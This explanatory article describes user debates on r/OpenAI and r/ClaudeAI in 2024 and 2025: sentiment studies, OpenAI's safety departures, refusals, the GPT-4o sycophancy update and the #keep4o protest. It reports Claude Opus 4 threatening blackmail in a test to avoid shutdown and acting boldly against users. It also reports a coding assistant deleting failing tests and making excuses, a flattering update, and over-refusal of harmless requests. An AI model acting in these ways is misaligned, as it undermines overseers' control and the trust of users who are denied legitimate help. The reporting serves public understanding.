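# r/OpenAI and r/ClaudeAI: User Communities and Their Safety Debates, 2024 to 2025

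## The two forums and how their posts have been measured

r/OpenAI and r/ClaudeAI are discussion forums on the website Reddit. People go there to talk about two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and about the chatbots those companies sell, ChatGPT and Claude. During 2024 and 2025 many of them went there to complain. They argued over refusals, where a model declines to do what the user asks, over the companies' usage policies, and over the tone the models took with them. They argued over usage limits, which cap how much a subscriber may use a model in a given period, and over "nerfing", the users' word for a company secretly making a model weaker after release. When members of OpenAI's safety staff left in May 2024, users argued about that too.

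Reading these arguments as evidence about the models takes some care, because votes on Reddit determine which complaints most people see. Researchers have also done much of their counting on a third forum, r/ChatGPT, which is far larger than either.

### Posts, votes and moderators

Reddit's topic forums are called subreddits, and their names begin with the prefix r/. A user starts a thread with a post, and others comment beneath it. According to Quartz, the company bans a few things across the whole site and otherwise lets each subreddit's users set their own norms, which unpaid moderators enforce. According to Reddit's own rules, votes also influence a forum's culture.

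Any user can vote a post up or down, and the post's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. Score and age together determine its place on the page. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of two posts with a score of 8, where the 30-minute-old post appears above the hour-old one. A post has to keep collecting votes to stay at the top.

Early votes matter a good deal to a Reddit post's final score. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes an experiment that ran from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on Reddit and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. Posts given an up-vote finished with significantly higher scores than untreated posts, and those given a down-vote finished significantly lower, once the top 1% of scores were excluded because they distort the average. *Rating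 Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the gain largely to visibility, because an early up-vote moves a new post to where more people see it, and the great majority of votes on Reddit are up-votes.

Some readers agree with a complaint that reaches the top of r/ClaudeAI, but lucky votes in its first hour may also have helped it get there. Its position doesn't measure how many users had the problem. The experiment is old and covered Reddit as a whole, so the size of the effect may well differ on a forum about Claude.

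### Who runs the two forums, and how large they are

r/OpenAI dates from 11 December 2015, according to the list of forums that Pessianzadeh and colleagues compiled for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025). Its moderators call it "unofficially-run", in the description that The Hive Index's *About r/OpenAI*, a page in a directory of online communities, reproduces. The moderators of r/ClaudeAI are blunter. The Hive Index's *About r/ClaudeAI* carries their statement that Anthropic "does not control or operate this subreddit", along with advice to take account problems to the company's support site. Both are current descriptions, and the wording in 2024 may have differed.

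Anthropic ran a contest on r/ClaudeAI from 15 August to 1 September 2025. Its *Built with Claude Contest Official Rules* required entrants to post something "cool" that they had built with Claude, with screenshots or a demo and at least one of their prompts. Anthropic's community page, *Where problem solvers think together*, also links to the subreddit and to the company's Discord chat server.

OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership with Reddit on 16 May 2024, covering access to Reddit content. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*. Neither the partnership nor the lawsuit is evidence of any influence on the volunteers who moderate the two forums.

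r/OpenAI is much larger than r/ClaudeAI. The Hive Index shows r/OpenAI gaining 864,000 members in 2023, 1.2 million in 2024 and 437,000 in 2025, and r/ClaudeAI gaining 118,000 in 2024 and 295,000 in 2025. These gains add up to roughly 2.1 million members for r/OpenAI at the end of 2024 and a little over 2.5 million a year later, compared with about 120,000 and 410,000 for r/ClaudeAI. A table in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) gives lower, undated figures of 1.9 million and 70,000, which would fit a count from some time in 2024. It also lists r/ChatGPT at 7.4 million, about four times its figure for r/OpenAI.

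Member counts mostly grow over time, so they are a poor guide to activity. In September 2025, Reddit replaced the public member count with weekly visitors and weekly contributions (Tubefilter, 2025), so the sizes it has displayed since then are not comparable with earlier ones.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the number of posts on that forum has not grown with the number of subscribers. Its 89,346 posters wrote a median of one post each, only 32 wrote more than 50, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. If r/OpenAI and r/ClaudeAI are similar, a wave of complaints there is more likely to come from many people posting once than from a few regulars. But both forums are smaller and could easily have a more stable group of regulars.

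### What can change under one model name

People who use Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o are using a service with several parts, and the company can change any of them without changing the name.

| Part | What it does | What a user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training, which turn a question into an answer | Nothing directly; only the answers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | The text, if the company publishes it |
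| Safety filters | Separate programs that check messages and answers and can block them | A blocked message, though seldom the rule behind it |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on the company's machines, with default settings such as how long the model reasons | Outages and slow answers, but not the cause of a drop in quality |
| Usage limits | Caps on use in a given period | The cap, on reaching it |

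Usage limits are the only part of the service that ordinary users can observe reliably. They judge the rest mostly by the answers they get, and the same question can get a good reply on one try and a poor one on the next even when the company has changed nothing.

But faults in the serving software are real. *Model output quality* (2025), a September incident report from Anthropic, confirms that some Claude models had been giving worse output under unchanged names and that the company had found more than one cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company had also acknowledged its own errors with Claude Code, its programming tool, after weeks of complaints in 2026.

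Habituation, which looks much the same as nerfing to users, may also explain some complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), which covers a dispute over Claude's default thinking settings, mentions that as people get used to what once felt magical, their expectations rise and they begin to notice flaws that were there all along.

In August 2024 Anthropic's Alex Albert responded to reports that Claude's answers had become less helpful. In a reply quoted by the programmer Willison, he said that Anthropic had made no changes to the "3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline". Inference is the running of a trained model, so on a plain reading the denial covers the weights and the serving software. It does not cover the system prompt or the usage limits, and it may not cover the filters.

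### A count of 668,063 posts

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) tracks opinion on 20 subreddits about AI systems, including r/OpenAI and r/ClaudeAI. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, collected every post from October 2022 to December 2025. They discarded about 181,000 that users or moderators had taken down, which left 668,063. r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI together supplied 68.1% of these, while r/ClaudeAI and two smaller forums about Anthropic supplied 6.5%.

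The researchers classified the posts using gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI makes available for download and that they ran on their own machines. It first identified the AI models named in each post, finding at least one in 363,546 posts. It then labelled each post that named a single model as positive, neutral or negative towards that model. The researchers instructed it to choose neutral unless the post's author clearly took a stance or reported a good or bad experience, so news items, shared prompts and requests for help mostly count as neutral.

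Three people labeled 150 posts to check the language model's labels. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The language model scored 0.82 against the human majority on weighted F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The published error rates imply that the model called 51 of the 150 posts negative where people found 42, and 34 positive where people found 26. The study therefore probably overstates both praise and complaint somewhat. Trends over time should be less affected, as long as the error stays about the same from year to year.

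The study also sorts posts by theme, though its theme figures deserve less trust than its sentiment figures. The language model generated 4,979 themes from 365 separate batches of posts, and the researchers merged them into 236, each with a question that decides whether a post belongs. For "Performance Decline Perception", the question is whether users notice a drop in response quality, speed or reliability. The human check was lighter for themes, since Rahimzadeh and colleagues read 20 sampled posts per theme to interpret the changes but did not score the theme labels against a human-labelled set. To save computing time, they also compared each post only with the themes from its own batch, so a complaint about usage limits could go uncounted if its batch had no such theme. Several themes also overlap ("Expectation Gap", "Expectation Mismatch", "Feature Expectation Gap").

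To see what a new model does to opinion, the researchers compare equal periods before and after its release: 46 days each way for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. They based these release windows on the shortest gaps between each company's releases, setting aside one OpenAI pair that came out three days apart. The result is the share of posts after the release minus the share before it. Take the theme "Pricing & Limits" around Claude 4.1, a release of August 2025. It applied to 12.2% of the 3,371 posts before the release and to 6.1% of the 2,695 posts after it:

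6.1% − 12.2% = −6.1 percentage points

The number of posts fell from about 410 to about 165. The researchers think complaints about the limits had moved to other themes, as users stopped anticipating a new weekly limit and started running into it.

Those same 2,695 posts serve as the "before" group for the next release, Claude 4.5, so negative sentiment after one release makes the next look better. The before-and-after difference also includes the effects of other events in those weeks. Anthropic's contest on r/ClaudeAI, for example, fell within the 55 days after Claude 4.1 and invited the kind of post that would count as favourable. Still, sentiment shifted by a statistically significant amount around 17 of the 35 releases in the study, compared with about two expected by chance. GPT-5 was among the clearest declines and Claude 4 among the clearest improvements.

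### The long trends

Over the whole period, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. For OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share fell from roughly 45% to 33% and the positive share barely changed. This may mean that the product annoyed more people, or that fewer people shared prompts and asked beginners' questions once ChatGPT was no longer new. Posts about Google's models show a milder version of the same pattern, so OpenAI's decisions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

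Opinion of Anthropic's models, by contrast, improved. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share of posts rose from about 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues estimate the trend using the median slope across all pairs of weeks, which limits the effect of a few extreme weeks. By this measure the changes were smaller, with the positive share rising 12.2 percentage points and the negative share falling 14.0. Positive posts did not outnumber negative ones until the week of 20 October 2025.

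The study found that the 17,559 posts about Claude on r/ClaudeAI and r/Anthropic were more negative than the 1,342 on other subreddits (36.7% against 28.7%), perhaps because paying customers take their problems to the forum named after the product. This makes it less likely that the favourable trend comes from a forum full of fans, but it doesn't explain the trend. r/ClaudeAI more than tripled its membership during 2025, and the newcomers may have liked Claude better than earlier members did. The study can't rule this out because it compares posts from different months and doesn't follow the same people over time.

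The researchers also collected no comments and ignored votes, so a complaint that thousands of people upvoted counts the same as one that nobody answered. They read only text, which excludes posts that consist of a screenshot. If moderators remove repetitive complaints, those are missing too. AI may have written some of the posts. The researchers point out that Reddit's users are probably more technical and quicker to adopt new tools than most chatbot users.

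The study hardly measures r/OpenAI, which is its main limitation for readers interested in that forum. r/ChatGPT supplied 85.8% of the posts about OpenAI's models and r/OpenAI only 11.0%, while r/ClaudeAI supplied 86.1% of those about Anthropic's. The OpenAI and Anthropic trends therefore mostly reflect r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI, respectively. If the share of negative posts were 20 percentage points higher on r/OpenAI than elsewhere, the pooled OpenAI figure would rise by only about two points.

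## Reactions to OpenAI's safety departures, and what users counted as a safety problem

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT with a lifelike speaking voice. The next day Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, followed on 15 May with a post on X that read only "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

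OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control an AI system more intelligent than themselves. Leike explained his exit on 17 May, writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then. It said it had begun merging the work into its other research groups weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

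Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had failed to give the team the computing power it had promised. The pledge was for 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Half a dozen unnamed sources said that the team never got anywhere near that, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them added that OpenAI had never said how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so a slow start didn't strictly break the pledge. That defence became much harder to use when OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

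Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. At the end of May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out the obvious problem that Altman would lead the committee.

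### What users made of the departures

There is little record of how r/OpenAI users reacted to the departures. The Daily Dot collected online reactions that week, but it took them from X and from r/singularity, a subreddit about a future in which AI outpaces human intelligence. People who join r/singularity have probably thought more about dangerous AI than the average ChatGPT subscriber. Users of r/OpenAI may also have discussed the departures, but this evidence doesn't show which view most of them held.

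The posters were also guessing, since Leike had not yet explained his resignation. Some on r/singularity linked the resignations to OpenAI's decisions to soften its ban on military uses and to lobby against open-source AI. One wrote that the top safety people were quitting or "perhaps being squeezed out", and called it bad news. Another blamed the same decisions but dismissed the idea that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person. This poster thought the company encouraged such rumours for publicity and to frighten governments into adopting rules that would favour it.

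On X, several people wanted to know what Sutskever had seen. One suggested a more mundane explanation, that departing staff held equity in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to leave quietly. Kahn's account supports this. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that allowed it to take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was embarrassed by it. Sutskever's warm farewell, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

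Nobody the Daily Dot quoted was indifferent or argued that safety staff had been holding up useful products. Some users may well have felt this way, but people who don't care about a resignation seldom comment on it, and a reporter has little reason to quote them when they do.

Salib (2024), a law professor, made the fullest case for alarm in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. Salib argued that anyone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic would want to work at the leading lab, with the best models to study and a chance to raise the alarm, and so would leave only if the company had given up on the problem. Salib also considered whether safety work had become unnecessary, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid jobs making the models more capable.

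The argument works better for Leike, who gave his reasons, than for Sutskever. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, which is reason enough to leave. Salib also rejects the idea that OpenAI's warnings were hype, because companies don't normally advertise by telling customers that the product might kill them. That is a fair reply to the charge of publicity-seeking, but a weaker one to the r/singularity poster's other charge, because a company that wants favourable regulation needs to frighten legislators and can tolerate worrying its customers.

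### How far the departures registered

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of Reddit posts assigned to the theme "Trust & Safety Concerns" fell by 5.8 percentage points around GPT-4o's release, while "Expectation Gap" rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any theme in the study. These figures might suggest that users barely noticed OpenAI's safety departures.

OpenAI had shown a model that could talk in real time and look through a phone's camera, but most of these features were missing from the released product. This explains the second figure, as posters asked where the features were and who would get them first. Opinion of the model itself hardly changed. Negative posts rose 1.6 points and positive posts fell 1.8, a shift that was not statistically significant.

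The fall in safety posts is much less trustworthy. A post counted only if it named exactly one model and contained some text of its own. The researchers told their language model to ignore a company name on its own, so a thread titled "Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI" would not qualify, and neither would a link to a news story with no added text. Most discussion of the departures would have taken these forms.

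The size of the fall is also suspicious. The total number of qualifying posts rose from 2,264 before the release to 3,879 after it. But the researchers tested the change in trust and safety posts with a method they reserved for comparisons where one count was below five, so about 130 posts before the release must have fallen to four or fewer afterwards. People don't normally drop a subject that completely, least of all in the weeks when a company's safety team is breaking up. A more likely cause is that the researchers matched posts to themes in batches. If the batches from late May and June didn't produce this theme, posts about safety could not have been counted under it.

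Some safety discussion may have been counted under "Expectation Gap", which covers mismatches between users' expectations and a model's "safety filtering" or abilities. Model launches may also draw discussion away from safety regardless of other events, since the safety theme also fell by 3.3 points around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025.

These figures mostly reflect r/ChatGPT. If r/OpenAI supplied the same 11% of posts in these weeks as over the whole study, it contributed about 430 of the 3,879 posts after the release. The study can't show whether r/OpenAI's members cared more about the departures than r/ChatGPT's did.

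### The risks that users reported

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, asked more directly what worries users. They gathered top-ranking posts about seven chatbots, and the comments on them, from 51 subreddits including r/OpenAI, r/ClaudeAI and r/ChatGPT. The posts date from November 2022 to 1 June 2025, and filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify each complaint about a risk and assign it to one of seven categories from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

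| NIST category | Share of reported risks | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.39% | Invented facts, inconsistent answers, misunderstood requests |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.35% | Unclear features, no reply to feedback |
| Secure and resilient | 9.27% | Outages, easily bypassed safeguards |
| Safe | 6.39% | Emotional dependence, dangerous advice, inappropriate content |
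| Fair | 4.52% | Stereotypes, help with cheating |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.85% | Training on users' conversations, data that users can't delete |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1.23% | Answers with no visible reasoning |

Users complained about reliability roughly nine times as often as about safety. Pessianzadeh and colleagues, in their study of trust in generative AI on Reddit, similarly found that technical performance and usability dominated. Li and colleagues interpret this as a ranking of needs, in which a chatbot has to work before users care whether it is fair or transparent. The gap may have more to do with how often people run into each problem. A daily ChatGPT user will catch it inventing a fact fairly soon, but may go years without getting dangerous advice.

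The 6.39% is also a rough figure. The language model chose the right category for 87% of 200 hand-labelled examples. Because reliability complaints far outnumber safety complaints, misfiling 3% of the reliability complaints under "Safe" would account for about a quarter of the safety total.

The seven chatbots attracted different complaints. ChatGPT drew significantly more reports under "Safe" than it would have if all seven had the same mix of complaints, and many of these concerned psychological harm. One user compared an update to "watching a friend being slowly lobotomized". Another complained that ChatGPT helps people justify bad behaviour and blame everyone around them, a tendency that caused a much bigger dispute after a 2025 update to GPT-4o. Claude was close to average under "Safe" but drew more reports than expected under "Secure and resilient", mostly about outages and interrupted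 service rather than hacking.

People who want a companion may choose ChatGPT, while programmers with a deadline may choose Claude, and each group will complain about what goes wrong for them. The difference in complaints therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is the more harmful product. Li and colleagues pooled all 51 subreddits for this comparison, so it describes ChatGPT's and Claude's users across Reddit rather than r/OpenAI or r/ClaudeAI specifically.

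None of the seven categories is meant for long-term risk from advanced AI. A comment about human extinction would have to go under "Safe", next to bad medical advice, or be left out. Like the release-window study, the search missed posts that mentioned OpenAI without naming a chatbot or model family, because "OpenAI" was not a search term. Superalignment aimed to prevent a catastrophe that no user had yet experienced, so a survey of bad experiences is a poor way to find out how many people worried about such a catastrophe.

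### Claude Opus 4's blackmail and whistleblowing

In May 2025, Anthropic's users had a safety story about a model they could use themselves, Claude Opus 4. The company's safety report described a fictional test in which the model was led to expect that engineers would switch it off. It often responded with blackmail, threatening to expose details of their private lives, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*.

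Another passage, which VentureBeat reproduced, caused more trouble. It described tests in which Opus 4 had acted against users who seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, by locking them out of systems or "bulk-emailing media and law-enforcement figures". According to the passage, earlier models had done this too, but less readily. Anthropic thought such behaviour might be appropriate in principle, but warned that the model could misfire when users gave it incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions that invite it to act boldly.

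Wccftech described an uproar among developers and users over privacy and safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, agreed that the model shouldn't behave this way but praised Anthropic for publishing its findings, their causes and its response. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, thought most of the outrage came from people who had misunderstood the test conditions after reading a post on X by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher. These reactions come from bloggers and the technology press, and it is unknown how opinion divided on r/ClaudeAI or how many people there saw the disclosures as marketing.

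The strength of the privacy objection depends on how someone uses Claude. In an ordinary chat window, Claude has no way to email the police, but a company that connects it to staff email and tells it to take initiative has more reason to worry, especially since Anthropic said the model could get the facts wrong. Switching to a competitor might not have helped. Dubach cites an experiment by Willison, who gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it.

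Rahimzadeh and colleagues were more likely to detect this dispute than the one over Leike, because it concerned a named model and most of the posts they studied about Anthropic's models come from r/ClaudeAI. Yet after Claude 4's release, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points and the share of positive ones rose by 5.3, the most favourable shift around any release they studied. They attribute it mainly to Claude Code, which Anthropic opened to everyone at the same time. Of the five themes that grew most, three were about coding and automation and one was about prices and limits. The fifth covers posts that describe the model as having human-like emotions or a personality, and could include some talk of blackmail, though the researchers don't connect the two.

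Opinion of Claude improved despite the disclosures, though the figures can't measure how many people the disclosures put off. Some of the complaints sampled around this release resemble problems that safety researchers study. One was about a coding assistant that kept removing failing tests and making excuses for it. In another, a user wrote that Claude "does whatever it wants and then asks to forgive it". Salib defines a misaligned AI as one that doesn't reliably act in line with human intentions and well-being, and both posts report misalignment by that definition.

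## Arguments over refusals, usage policies and model personality

Users also complained that models refused harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily.

Comparing these complaints between r/OpenAI and r/ClaudeAI is harder. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used two themes that cover refusals, but their results for OpenAI mostly reflect r/ChatGPT. One of the two themes also covers reduced capabilities, so it groups posts about a model becoming less able with posts about a model refusing to write a violent story.

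### What people dislike about a refusal

The usual defence of refusing is that a model has the request but little information about the person making it. Someone who asks for classic jokes may be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to turn into insults. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this example in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. In each of eight rounds, they assigned each participant a good or bad motive and showed them a question with a prewritten answer. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration, giving 3,840 ratings in all.

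| Type of answer | What the user gets | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | Best, whatever the motive |
| Partial help | General information, with no mention of holding anything back | Least disliked of the refusals |
| Refusal with reasons | A no and an explanation | In between; better than redirection on openness |
| Redirection | A no and an offer of something safer | In between |
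| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." | Worst |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered positive ratings more than twice as much as partial help did. Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference overall, though in one analysis those assigned a bad motive resented refusals more than those assigned a good one. An angry post about a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model was wrong to refuse.

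The ratings may not reflect a drawback of partial help, which Zheng and colleagues define as a vague answer that looks cooperative but does not disclose any refusal. A participant playing a humorist loses nothing by getting such an answer, but a paying customer could waste an hour on it before realising that the model had withheld help, and might then suspect nerfing.

The researchers also tested nine models from AI companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they seldom gave partial help. This may be partly because reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial help last among the refusals.

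### Whether refusing makes a model safer

Over-refusals would be easier to defend if they were an unavoidable result of stopping harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested whether they are on 21 models that anyone can download. In one of their examples, Llama 3 refused to help with a website for debatable content, focused on freedom of speech.

The researchers found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it went along with harmful ones. On one test, a small Qwen model refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% and gave unsafe answers to 11.7%. A company can evidently build a model that refuses little and is still fairly safe.

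But Al Hasan and Biswas tested no GPT or Claude models, and comparing different models can't show what happens when one company makes its own model less cautious. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave the same 726 prompts to GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, and to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models refused outright less often and produced harmful content more often.

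This doesn't settle whether users got what they wanted, because professional testers wrote every prompt to draw out something harmful. A model could become more willing to answer these prompts and still refuse to write a murder scene for a novelist. The older tests that use harmless prompts no longer help much. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models through ten public sets of prompts and found that they now refuse few of the harmless prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. A company could cite that result as evidence that it had fixed over-refusal, but the models may only have got better at prompts of that kind.

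The wording of refusals has changed too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 and finds that they came to apologise less and more often judge the request and suggest something else. Claude 3 Opus, the oldest Anthropic model in the comparison, already judged requests, and later Claude models also apologise less. People who felt lectured by Claude in 2024 may have been reacting to the judgmental wording as much as to the refusals themselves.

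### The supposed ban on medical and legal advice

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI merged its usage policies into a single list. It prohibited, among other things, "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The betting company Kalshi said in a since-deleted post on X that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was untrue and that the model would behave as before.

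The policy text mostly supports Singhal. It restricts what people may use the service for, and explaining what a diagnosis or contract clause means isn't tailored advice. OpenAI's earlier policy had a similar restriction in its rules for developers building products on the company's models.

But the users' reading had some basis, because the new list applied to everyone. A person who described their own symptoms to ChatGPT and asked what to do could reasonably wonder whether they were breaking a rule, and Singhal's assurance about the model's behaviour didn't address this.

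A usage policy is a poor guide to what a model will answer, because a safety filter can block far more than the written rules suggest. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a test on rare diseases in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every question, while GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none. Most of Fable 5's refusals were empty responses, which suggests that a filter stopped the questions before the model began to answer.

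According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model was supposed to take over whenever Fable 5 refused a request. The researchers logged 1,945 refusals across all their tests and found no case where it did. They used Anthropic's API, so Claude app users may have had a different experience. Still, Fable 5 is a clear exception to the idea that each new version refuses less.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

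In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

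Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

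OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. On r/ChatGPT, one user reported that the model had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI described more serious effects, including answers that fed people's anger or urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

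The complaints on Reddit and the favourable test results could be compatible. People may prefer a flattering answer when they see one or two, but tire of the flattery after a weekend.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back future releases that behaved badly, even if users seemed happy with them. It also promised to announce even small changes. It had said little about this update because it expected users to find it subtle.

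### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them wanted the old model's warmth back. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

The users who mocked GPT-4o in April and those who mourned it in August may have been largely different people. They were also talking about different versions, since the flattering April version lasted only a few days.

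Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points in the 46 days after GPT-5's release, while the negative share rose by 10.3 points. This was the worst shift around any of OpenAI's major releases since GPT-4. Most of the posts came from r/ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a companion, while others complained that GPT-5 had disrupted their writing or coding, or that they could no longer choose an older model.

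Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest on X using 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with 6% doing both. One user who had named their companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

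Few people who welcomed GPT-4o's removal would have used the hashtag, and nearly 60% of the posts fit none of Lai's categories.

Lai argues that taking away the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. But Lai identified both kinds of language by searching for keywords, and someone who writes that OpenAI took away their choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. Asking users why they joined in would give more convincing evidence of the link.

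A larger collection of posts from X suggests that the protest had several motives. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons.

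### Whether the newer models were colder

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and ran each one five times with three OpenAI models. An AI system scored each of the 2,100 answers out of 10.

| Quality scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
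|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough that they could be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. The gap in noticing a crisis was much wider at some points in a conversation than on average. When a 17-year-old character began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that conversation. However, GPT-5-mini was more likely than GPT-4o to give advice that should have come from a professional.

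The empathy result is weaker evidence against the users' complaint than it looks. Keeman and Keeman gave every model a system prompt telling it to "Be warm", which may have removed the difference users were complaining about. They also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the main GPT-5.

The scoring system is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts' scores. An answer can also score highly for acknowledging someone's feelings and still lack the manner a user had grown fond of. The evidence that GPT-4o sometimes missed a crisis is more useful, though it comes from the same scoring system.

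### Moving sensitive chats to another model

Paying users who got GPT-4o back soon found that other models sometimes answered them instead. On 2 September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), regardless of which model the user had selected. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject turned to "sensitive and emotional topics", and that it would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

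Opinion improved after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November. The positive share of posts rose by 3.1 percentage points and the negative share fell by 4.3. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery and attribute it more to fading anger over GPT-5 than to enthusiasm for the new model.

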